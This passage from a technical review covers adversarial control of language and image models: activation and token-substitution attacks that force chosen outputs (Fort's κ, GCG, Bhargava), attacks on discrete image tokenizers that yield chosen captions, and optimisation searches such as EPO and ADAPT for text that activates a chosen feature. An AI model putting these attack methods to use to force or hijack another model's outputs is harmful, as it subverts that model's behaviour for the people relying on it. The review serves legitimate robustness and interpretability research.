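In Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, κ was 24.2, so changing one token's activations could determine about 24 output tokens. Placing up to 100 random tokens between the changed token and the output did not measurably weaken the attack. With about 2,000 in between, the attack could still determine about eight output tokens.

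To compare models, Fort converted κ into bits:

κ = d · p / (χ · log₂ V)

where d is the number of values in a vector, p is the number of bits in each value, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The remaining term, χ, is the number of input bits that the attacker has to control to determine one output bit. For Pythia-70M, one vector has 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, and the 24.2 output tokens have about 378. Dividing one by the other gives a χ of about 21.7.

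Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues provided a later, independent check in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). They put one trainable vector in front of a text and optimised the vector until the unchanged model could reproduce the text. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes the same effect. Kuratov and colleagues recorded the longest text on which the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one. The table shows their results for random words. These resemble Fort's random tokens but are probably slightly easier to reproduce, because a familiar word may consist of several tokens.

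| Model | Numbers in a vector | Tokens fixed (Fort) | χ (Fort) | Tokens fixed (Kuratov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 | – |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 | 139 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 | – |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 | – |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | – | – | 316 |
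| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | – | – | 792 |

The two studies agree closely on two of the three models both tested. Kuratov and colleagues also confirmed that control grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 32 vectors, Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens of ordinary prose, nearly as many as it can process at once. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, somewhat fewer than proportional growth would give.

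The constant χ varies more between models than Fort suggests. The paper's abstract puts it between about 16 and 25, but it is 49 for Phi-1. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same size, yet one vector fixes more than twice as many tokens in the Llama model, which in bits gives a χ of about 6 for Llama and 15 for Pythia. Kuratov and colleagues found that newer models generally make better use of their input vectors than older ones of similar size, and attribute this to better training. The size of the vector therefore limits an attacker's control, but how close the attacker can get to that limit depends on the model.

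### Vectors compared with substituted tokens

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by substituting tokens. The search started with a random text of 40 tokens and worked through its opening positions in order. At each position, it tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one with the lowest loss. For a 50% success rate, it had to replace 11.7 tokens to force one chosen output token, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four. Fort summarises this as about eight input tokens for each output token, or a κ of 0.12.

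Changing vectors was therefore about 200 times as effective as substituting tokens. The theory predicts a factor of about 525, because a vector has 8,192 bits and a token about 15.6. Once the difference in bits is taken into account, the two kinds of attack differ by a factor of 2.6, with χ at 21.7 for vectors and 8.3 for tokens. The paper's introduction gives the difference as "within a factor of 2", which is true only for the one-token targets, where the factor is about 1.9.

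A factor of 2.6 is still a fairly good match for a theory this simple, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction counts all 16 bits of every number in the vector and Fort says the model very likely doesn't use them all. If about six bits made a difference, the two values of χ would be equal. If only two did, tokens would look less effective per bit than vectors instead of more. Until someone measures how many bits matter, the theory can predict only the rough size of the difference.

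The vector attack has more bits to work with, but it can also follow a gradient in small steps. The token search used no gradient and never returned to a position after filling it, even though a token chosen first may be a bad choice once the others are in place. Some of the 200-fold difference may therefore come from the search method rather than from the number of bits. Fort also set no limit on the size of the added vectors, so the experiment shows that a suitable vector exists, but not that one lies close to the original, as it does for images.

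A better search might have needed fewer tokens, but the best comparable evidence suggests only a modest improvement for single output tokens. Bhargava and colleagues used GCG for all but the shortest prompts, on Falcon-7B, a model about 100 times as large as Fort's. They drew target tokens evenly from the most likely to the least likely. With up to ten added tokens, they reached 46% of these targets, which is close to Fort's 50% with about 12. Some of the least likely tokens needed four or fewer added tokens, and among the targets they reached, unlikely tokens needed no more than likely ones. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Bhargava and colleagues used Wikipedia passages instead of random tokens, and the true share of reachable targets may be higher than 46%.

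### Telling the model to repeat a text

For longer targets, a person can easily beat the ratio of eight to one by writing an instruction such as "Repeat this string and say nothing else", followed by the target. If the instruction takes ten tokens, fixing 100 output tokens takes 110 input tokens, or 1.1 for each. At Fort's ratio it would take more than 800. As the target gets longer, the ratio approaches one input token per output token, which is the lowest possible for random text according to the counting argument.

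Large models can mostly follow an instruction to copy a string exactly. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copy random strings almost perfectly but do much worse on long runs of the same letter, where they often stop too early or too late. In a repeated string, the letters just copied appear in many places in the original, so the model can't use them to tell how far it has got. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), which lists many ways of asking for an exact copy, also treats copying as an unsolved problem.

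Models can also copy without instructions. *Repeat After Me* (2024) gave pretrained language models two copies of a passage and the first word of a third, and tested whether they would complete it. Transformers, the usual type of language model, did this well on long passages and less well when the words were in random order. Copying this way takes about two input tokens for each output token. Fort's ratio may be roughly right for Pythia-70M, which may be too small to copy reliably, but it is not a limit on text in general.

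In *Claudini*'s benchmark, the problem was finding a solution, not a shortage of possible inputs. A short instruction to repeat the target would have solved the task, but most searches came nowhere near it. The GPT-2 tests show the same problem even more clearly. The model's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token inputs, so a target that appears once in a million tries has roughly 2,500 solutions of that length, and far more at longer lengths.

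There may be no method that always finds a suitable token prompt quickly. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard. The proof constructs transformers in which finding a prompt amounts to solving a standard logic problem. It therefore shows that some models are hard to search, but doesn't establish that the models people use are among them.

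The number of possible inputs matters more when one text has to work on many questions (a large n in Fort's law). Yu and colleagues proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers by token prompts whose length grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the answers. Earlier work had shown that trained vectors can make a suitable transformer memorise any finite set of answers.

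But vectors have limits too. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) trained a model to predict the tosses of coins with every possible bias, then tried to adapt it to a mixture of just two coins. Trained vectors improved its predictions but could not make them optimal. The paper argues that pretraining strongly restricts what real tokens can make a model do, and that using vectors removes only some of these restrictions.

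### Continuous pixels and discrete tokens inside the model

Ordinary text models have discrete inputs but process continuous vectors. Some recent image models do the opposite, which makes it possible to test whether discreteness inside a model protects it. These models use a discrete image tokenizer, which turns a picture into a sequence of tokens from a fixed list called a codebook. An encoder first computes a vector hᵢ for each position i in the sequence. The tokenizer then replaces this vector with the nearest entry eₖ in the codebook:

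token at position i = the k that minimises ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖₂

The rest of the model receives only the codebook entries. A small change to the picture usually moves hᵢ without changing its nearest entry, so the true gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere. The attacker gets around this by ignoring the replacement of hᵢ with its nearest entry on the backward pass, a method that also works against image defences that round pixel values. Researchers call the result a straight-through gradient.

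Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked several models of this kind in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. A classifier that uses the tokenizer UniTok labelled 67.3% of ImageNet test pictures correctly before the attack and 0% after AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255. The same attack also reduced its accuracy to 0% on two easier sets of pictures, from 99.2% and 85.7%. A model that uses another tokenizer, TiTok, fell from 93.6% to 2.6% on one of those sets at 2/255 and to 0% at 4/255.

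Targeted attacks worked too. In one example, Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered a picture of fruit by up to 4/255 to bring its vectors closer to those of a dog picture. A language model that reads images through UniTok then described a Samoyed. This attack used only the tokenizer, not the much larger language model behind it. With access to the whole model, they could also make it caption an image with an exact sentence of their choice. They showed examples of these captions but gave no success rate.

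Discrete tokens inside a model therefore don't explain why text is harder to attack, because an image attacker can still change the pixels by small amounts. Each change shifts the encoder's vectors a little, and after enough steps some of them cross into the region of a different codebook entry, without the attacker having to choose that entry directly. Text has no encoder in front of the tokens to turn small changes into new tokens, so the attacker has to choose the tokens directly.

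The tokenizer also limits how much information reaches the rest of the model. If its codebook has 4,096 entries, 128 image tokens carry at most 1,536 bits, about as much as 100 text tokens. The attack on a classifier still succeeds, because changing a label takes very few bits. The 615,000 bits of possible changes to a picture therefore can't be the whole reason image attacks work so well, since most of those bits never get past the tokenizer.

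Changing tokens also doesn't always change the model's output. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked two models that use TiTok, and even the attacks that failed to change the label altered an average of 125 or 126 of the 128 tokens. Many codebook entries seem to be nearly interchangeable, so an attacker has to move the vectors in a useful direction as well as across a boundary between entries. The researchers therefore aimed their attacks at the vectors rather than the tokens.

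Some attacks on UniTok changed the predicted class, but a picture redrawn from the attacked picture's tokens still looked much like the original, and the classifier labelled it correctly. Adversarial training improved robustness more than discrete tokens did. After adversarial training of the encoder alone, with a budget of 4/255, the UniTok classifier still labelled 99.2% of unaltered pictures correctly on the easiest set, and its accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 0% to 92.1%.

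## Constructing text that activates a chosen feature, 2018 to 2026

Researchers can study what a neuron in a language model responds to by constructing a text that activates it as strongly as possible, as feature visualisation does with images. Early attempts met the same obstacles as attacks on text. They worked on a small model but not reliably on BERT. Since 2024, searches over real tokens have found texts that activate most of the features tested more strongly than the best dataset examples do. The texts are often strange, and researchers disagree about whether making them more fluent makes them better explanations.

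### Dreaming with BERT

In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to maximise the activation of single neurons in BERT with Gumbel-softmax, the continuous relaxation that the text attack GBDA later used. They gradually lowered the temperature during the search, so that each position's mixture of token embeddings narrowed to almost a single token.

Each run started from one of the ten sentences that most activated the neuron in a large corpus, so the search only had to improve on a good text. Bäuerle and Wexler also measured the activation after replacing every mixture with its highest-weighted token. Early in a run, the mixtures activated the neuron more than these real tokens did, and the gap narrowed as the temperature fell. In one successful run, the neuron's activation on the real text rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence turned into gibberish. Other runs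 ended with text that activated the neuron less than the starting sentence had. Changing one word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but neither worked reliably.

They found two likely reasons. In one run, the word "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but the search had given it very little weight early on and could not bring it back. The search ended up choosing among three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. To see how this can happen, suppose embeddings have two numbers and the neuron's activation is their product. Token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1) and "hands" is (0.4, 0.4). An equal mixture of A and B is (0.5, 0.5), which gives 0.25, while "hands" gives 0.16, so the search drops "hands". When the falling temperature forces a choice between A and B, either one gives 0.

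The other reason was that some neurons respond to one token but not to tokens with similar embeddings. The word "for" strongly activated one neuron, but the words closest to it in embedding space did not, so gradient-based search had little to guide it towards "for".

Bäuerle and Wexler concluded that feature visualisation for text was not working, but they did not think the optimisation was at fault. When they recorded an entire layer's activations for a sentence and searched for text that reproduced them, they recovered much of the sentence, especially from early layers. From later layers, the search sometimes returned "interests" for "duties" and "venues" for "sites". A whole layer gives the search far more information about each word than a single neuron does, which probably explains why this search worked better.

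### Earlier success on a smaller model

Bäuerle and Wexler took their method from *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, which used it in 2018 on a much smaller model trained on 566,435 image captions. The model contained two recurrent networks with shared word embeddings, one that predicted the next word of a caption and one that predicted visual features of the scene.

The paper compared four optimisation methods with a plain search through the captions. Only Gumbel-softmax found text that activated the feature more strongly than the captions did. Optimising unrestricted token weights or ordinary softmax mixtures did worse than the search, as did optimising the embeddings and rounding to the nearest word. The optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest word, where 1 means the same direction. The misspellings below come from the model's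 vocabulary.

| Target neuron | Best five words in the captions | Activation | Five words from optimisation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visual neuron | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |

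The constructed texts revealed network behavior that the real captions had obscured. Real captions nearly always include words such as "a" or "and", but the texts constructed for the visual network rarely did, so the network seems to ignore these words. Texts for the other network sometimes kept grammatical sequences such as "under an", which suggests it had learned some syntax. The "race" neuron responded to motorbikes as well as horses, but the caption that activated it most mentioned only a horse.

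These neurons were probably easier targets than BERT's, because the single neurons tested were all in the model's output layers, and each one in the next-word network stood for a known word.

### Vectors far from any word

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) suspected that using only real words hid what a neuron responds to. For each of 924 neurons in BERT, they optimised one input that did not have to match a real token, then tried every token in the vocabulary in the same position. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real token for each neuron produced 1.28 on average, about 3% as much.

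The optimised vectors did not resemble words. Their cosine similarity with the nearest word averaged 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between unrelated words such as "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most, so rounding each vector to the nearest word would almost always have picked the wrong one.

Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single neurons do not encode words and that explaining them with words is unfaithful. The second conclusion is doubtful, because BERT never receives vectors like theirs in ordinary use, and a neuron's response to them may be weak evidence of how it handles text. They suggest that the vectors may be adversarial, like the noisy images that feature visualisation produces without constraints. They also tested only one-word inputs, which would miss a neuron that responds to phrases.

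Groups of neurons gave better results. For each of 100 words, the researchers picked the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised a vector to activate the whole group. The word nearest to the optimised vector was the original word 67% of the time with groups of 250 neurons, and never with groups of ten. This shows that optimisation can recover a word when the target specifies it well enough. It does not prove that BERT stores words in groups of 250 neurons, because the researchers used each word to choose its group.

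### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, avoided rounding by searching over real tokens from the start. They extended GCG, which shortlists token swaps by gradient and tests them on the model, with a preference for fluent text. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), looks for the prompt t that maximises

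L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ H(m(t₁ … tᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)

Here f(t) is the activation of the chosen feature, n is the number of tokens, and H is the cross-entropy of the language model m's prediction for each next token. Fluent text has a low average cross-entropy, and λ sets the weight of fluency relative to activation.

The best λ differs from feature to feature, so EPO works with several at once. In the main experiments it used eight values from 0.1 to 10 and ran as follows:

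1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Compute the gradient for each prompt, and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one randomly chosen swap from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the variant with the highest L_λ. One variant may win for several values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, pick a λ at random, keep only the best prompt for it and discard the others.

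The fifth step discards most of the prompts because the search often gets stuck. This makes the results worse at first, but they usually recover and improve within about ten rounds. A full run tests 76,800 variants and took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

The result is a set of prompts along a Pareto frontier, where prompts with higher activation are less fluent. In one test, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, predict "dog" as the next word. The target f was the logit of "dog" minus the highest other logit. They rejected any prompt containing "dog" because the search otherwise tended to repeat the word. The table shows four of the results. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy, so lower values mean more fluent text.

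| Prompt | Lead of "dog" over the next best token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 |
| "canine not running" with fragments of computer code | 4.57 | 6,718 |

Of these four, the second has the highest L_λ when λ is 10, the third when λ is 1 and the fourth when λ is 0.1. A researcher can therefore run the search first and then choose how fluent the text should be.

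### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in Pythia-12B. Nearly every prompt that activated it above 5 contained a phrase such as "for example", "i.e." or "so if". The neuron also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations like "ie for example" activated it strongly, which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases that writers rarely use together.

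EPO's prompts with a cross-entropy of 4 activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. That cross-entropy is close to the average of 3.7 for ordinary 12-token passages. Less fluent prompts raised the activation to 10.2. However, the highest activation in a run depended heavily on the random start, ranging from 2.4 to 10.2.

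A stronger activation did not always make a neuron easier to explain. EPO's prompts activated another neuron more strongly than the best dataset example did, but they contained list numbers, the word "depending" and terms for components, with no obvious common theme.

A broader test used 50 random directions in the model's internal vectors at each of seven layers. With no limit on fluency, EPO's prompts matched these directions better than the best texts from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When the researchers required a cross-entropy below 6, the Pile texts matched slightly better. EPO's clearest advantage is therefore in unusual text. It also takes less compute for studying only a few features, since scanning a dataset takes the same compute for one feature as for thousands.

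### Sparse autoencoder features as targets

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A language model seems to represent more features than its vectors have dimensions by assigning them to overlapping directions, which need not line up with neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate them. It takes an internal vector x and computes

f = activation function(W_enc x + b_enc)

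x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f has many more entries than x. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b so that x̂ stays close to x while most entries of f are zero. Ideally, each entry then represents one feature, such as text about magnets, and its value is the feature's activation. The same search can maximise that value instead of a neuron's activation.

Later in 2024, other researchers ran a version of EPO on SAE features from GPT-2 and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. For one GPT-2 feature that seemed to respond to text about legalisation, the first run produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the feature more than anything in a sample of about three million tokens. The Gemma prompts mostly matched what the dataset examples suggested, but the prompts for one feature that had seemed to concern prohibitions were mainly about meetings. *ADAPT* describes the prompts from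 this line of work as moderately interpretable.

### ContextBench

These trials used few features and no common standard, so it was hard to compare methods. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard set of 102 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. The features vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. Each property has three levels, and each of the 27 combinations has at least two features. Adding Llama 3.1 8B later brought the benchmark to 205 features, but the detailed results cover the original 102.

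The researchers also proposed two ways to help EPO change several tokens together, since a search that swaps one token at a time can get stuck. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist sends its current prompts to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and adds the variations it generates. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of tokens that activate the feature most, along with a random selection of the others. It then fills in the rest with LLaDA, a language model that can use the words on both sides of a gap.

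In the main comparison, a text counted only if its average cross-entropy was between 3 and 9. The last column gives the average activation as a multiple of the strongest activation recorded in the dataset.

| Method | Features on which it beat the dataset examples | Average relative activation |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 3.79 |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 3.56 |
| EPO | 95% | 3.11 |
| GCG | 69% | 2.11 |
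| GPT-4o alone | 17% | 0.45 |

GPT-4o had a description of the feature and the dataset examples, but no access to the model's activations. Sometimes the description misled it. One feature responded mainly to the digit "1", which its published description did not make clear. EPO found this, but GPT-4o did not. For another feature, the strongest dataset examples named recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations by naming famous people from the past.

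But the fluency limit was generous. It allowed a cross-entropy of up to 9, a perplexity of about 8,100, while Thompson and colleagues treated text as ordinary only below 6, a perplexity of about 400. Dataset examples might win more often under the stricter limit, as they did slightly in the test with random directions. The activation scale is also imperfect, since one dataset example scored 35 when none should score above 1. The win rates are therefore more trustworthy than the averages.

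### ADAPT

*ADAPT*, from February 2026, focuses on the risk that the search gets stuck. Some features respond to a single token, which a search that starts in the wrong place may never find. ADAPT therefore begins with a broad, gradient-free search and keeps several groups of prompts separate so that one early success does not dominate the search.

1. Take single tokens as starting points and divide them among three groups. In each group, repeatedly add tokens that the model considers likely, and keep the 30 texts that activate the feature most. Some of the new tokens go in the middle of the text. The target is the activation at the last token, so a search that could only add to the end would keep moving the target.
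2. Take the best prompts found at any length, up to about ten tokens, and improve them for 25 rounds. In each round, choose at random between two kinds of change. One swaps in tokens from the 512 with the best gradient scores, as GCG does. The other uses tokens that the model itself predicts, inserting them if the prompt is still short.
3. Run the model on the new candidates and subtract a fluency penalty from each activation.
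4. Keep the best two prompts in every group. Give the remaining places to the candidates that most improve on their own group's previous best, but limit how many places one group can take.

The model's own proposals can supply useful tokens that the gradient undervalues, and they make the search cheaper, since they need no backward pass.

The fluency penalty grows during the search. In round i, the score of a prompt is

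activation − λᵢ · max(0, average cross-entropy − τ)

where λᵢ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(i − t_mid)))

The threshold τ allows some odd text without a penalty. In the experiments, λ_max was 3. With a midpoint t_mid of round 15 and a steepness s of 0.5, the weight λᵢ would be 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. The search can therefore go through gibberish early on before it finds the right words, but has to make the text more readable as the weight rises.

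The researchers compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST on 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. BEAST builds texts by adding likely tokens, without using gradients. They counted a win for a method whenever it reached a higher activation than another.

| Comparison | Features on which the first method won |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
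| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG against BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST against EPO | 50.2% |

GCG did better than BEAST in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, and the two methods often failed on different features. This supports combining them, as ADAPT does. ADAPT performed more evenly across layers.

The ContextBench and ADAPT results differ largely because only ContextBench took fluency into account. In ContextBench, EPO beat GCG on 92% of features, but most of GCG's texts were too unnatural to count. Ignoring fluency put EPO at a disadvantage in the ADAPT comparison, because much of its search goes to fluent versions of similar prompts. EPO also ran for only 50 rounds in that comparison, compared with 300 in its original experiments.

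One run took about 80 seconds on a single graphics processor. The sparse autoencoder for one layer has roughly 16,000 features, so running the method on all of them would take about 15 days at that rate. The method is therefore more practical for studying selected features than for cataloguing a whole model.

ADAPT can also look for text that activates two features at once. Simply adding the activations would let the search maximise one and ignore the other, so the researchers combined activations a and b as

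(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Activations of 5 and 5 then score 5,120, while 10 and 0 score 10. For a feature about Marvel films and one about magnets, the search found a text containing "Stark magnet" (Stark is a Marvel character's surname). The search failed for some pairs, especially when both features responded only to particular tokens and would have needed different words in the same place.

### Fluent and unconstrained text

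Graham and colleagues argue that fluent text makes a better explanation because it is more likely to appear when a model is in use and to reveal a general pattern. *ADAPT* questions whether the fluency penalty is necessary. A search for a certain output can succeed in many ways, whereas a search that maximises an internal feature already specifies which part of the model must respond.

The story task in ContextBench shows how a search can reach an output target in an unintended way. The search rewrites one sentence of a short story to make a specific later word more likely. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target was "rash", meaning hasty. EPO produced a nonsensical sentence that mentioned shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word itself in eight. EPO-Assist, which used GPT-4o to suggest more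 natural sentences, did so in two.

*ADAPT* tested the fluency penalty on SAE features by adding it to GCG at four strengths. On 50 mostly difficult features, higher penalties lowered the activations. Three raters, one of them an author, also judged texts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). GCG's texts were no easier to interpret with a moderate fluency penalty than without it. Ratings correlated with activation at 0.645, and ADAPT's texts were rated significantly higher than GCG's with or without the penalty.

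That is good evidence that a stronger search helps more than a constant fluency penalty, but it doesn't show that fluency penalties are useless, because ADAPT applies one late in the search. The raters saw a description of each feature and its dataset examples before they judged the texts. Their ratings therefore measure how well a text fits a known pattern, and judging that is easier than working out an unknown pattern. A text that revealed a pattern missing from the dataset could not get the top rating.

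Fluency penalties can hide real triggers. A misspelling such as "exmaple" raises the cross-entropy, so a strong penalty would favour prompts without it even though the neuron responds to it. Penalties can also introduce words unrelated to the feature. In the work on Gemma, many prompts began with fragments such as "increa", apparently because the model assigned them a high probability at the start of a text. The researchers had to add a standard opening to every prompt to prevent this. Repeating a word can also produce very low cross-entropy, so ContextBench set both a lower and an upper limit on cross-entropy.

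In unconstrained text, the token that matters may sit among nine that don't. If a prompt activates the feature only moderately, the activation may come from overlap between several features, so the prompt may not show what any one of them represents. Thompson and colleagues partly addressed this by testing replacements for the token at each position. If every replacement sharply lowered the activation, the original token mattered.

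Both kinds of text can also mislead by showing only what activates a feature most. The "example" neuron responded to many unrelated texts at activations below 5, and a researcher who saw only the strongest prompts would miss them. Thompson and colleagues suggest optimising for variety, as researchers have done with images, to find texts that activate a feature less strongly.

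## How explanation research on text works around the difficulty, 2018 to 2026

Even the best searches for text that activates a chosen feature take a minute or more per feature, and they often return odd text. Most explanation research on text therefore uses substitutes, such as text from an existing collection or edits written by a person or a language model. These substitutes are easier to obtain and read, but a researcher can mistake a quirk of the collection or the writer for a property of the model.

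### Searching existing text

Dataset search runs the model on a large collection of text, records how strongly a neuron responds to each passage, and returns the passages with the strongest responses. It can also be used to study a direction v. If the model turns each sentence into a vector x, the search returns the sentences with the largest x · v. For a single neuron, v is 1 at that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else. The search needs no gradient, and one pass over the collection is enough for every neuron. The examples are real text, but the search can return only what the collection contains.

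In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at neurons in its last layer. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each collection suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

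The study measured how common this was by having pairs of annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether it contained top examples or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

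Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is poor evidence that the model uses the neuron for a particular purpose.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the fact that BERT places similar sentences close together and the four collections occupy largely separate regions. Sorting a country's towns from north to south would have a similar effect. The ten most northerly towns probably lie near one another and share a landscape or a dialect, but "north" doesn't mean that dialect, and another country's northern towns will share something else.

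A few unusual sentences can also dominate the results. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the rest made up 48% of all top examples, and one question about a rap lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted after the researchers removed these outliers. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one found about three times as many per set as another.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, but most of the trends found in one collection did not hold in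 the others.

One remedy is to search several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it used the Pile, which combines many sources, and studied neurons that each predict one particular next word. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. A broader collection makes a false pattern less likely, but the search is still limited to existing text.

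### Labels written by language models

A sparse autoencoder may have a million features, too many for people to read examples for each. Researchers therefore give a feature's top examples to a language model, which writes a short label such as "Olympic athletes". If those examples show only part of what activates the feature, the label will be too narrow.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels on Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one into the other, so the alphabet can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same. For 300 sentences, Karne selected features of Gemma 3 27B that responded to both the English original and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described content rather than style or language. The table shows how often these features failed to respond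 to other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In the deepest layer tested, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. That ratio overstates the gap, because the selection favoured features that work well in English and Russian. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem. In the same layer, the features missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text. A related feature may respond instead, so the model may still represent the meaning. But readers can't tell from a feature's label where the label stops being accurate.

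Translation gives a researcher new text with a known meaning. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) instead gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the ten activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer.

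To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with genuine examples for that feature. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the genuine ones, and gave the same rating to 83% of further genuine examples. The features therefore seem not to activate on some texts that a reader would expect to activate them. The study covers only about a fifth of the features sampled, because the others activated too rarely or did not activate on shortened examples. The language model also imitates texts that dataset search has already found, so it is unlikely to produce an unrelated kind of text that activates the feature too.

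Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, avoided the collection. Their agent places every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, in a short template such as "The" followed by the token, and records which ones activate the feature. It then writes an explanation and revises it after further tests. They scored each explanation by how often texts that fitted it activated the feature and similar texts that didn't fit it failed to. Over 100 features, explanations that started from single tokens scored 72.7% before revision and 88.5% after. Those that started from dataset examples scored 82.1% and 91.4%. After revision, single tokens come close to dataset examples, and they suit a researcher who wants to study only a few features. The remaining gap may come from features that need a phrase or a longer context, which a single token in a template can't provide.

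The language models that write explanations often grade them too, with no correct answers to compare against. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used agreement between the models as a partial check. Three language models explained each of 16,384 features, three measures scored the explanations, and a person inspected selected cases before a classifier labelled the rest. Agreement helps find explanations that one model got wrong, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share a bias.

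### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A researcher who wants to explain one decision can edit the input that produced it. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would have led to a different output. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who would have been accepted with €5,000 more in annual salary and one fewer outstanding loan. To find such a change for an input x and a desired output y, a program can

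minimise d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

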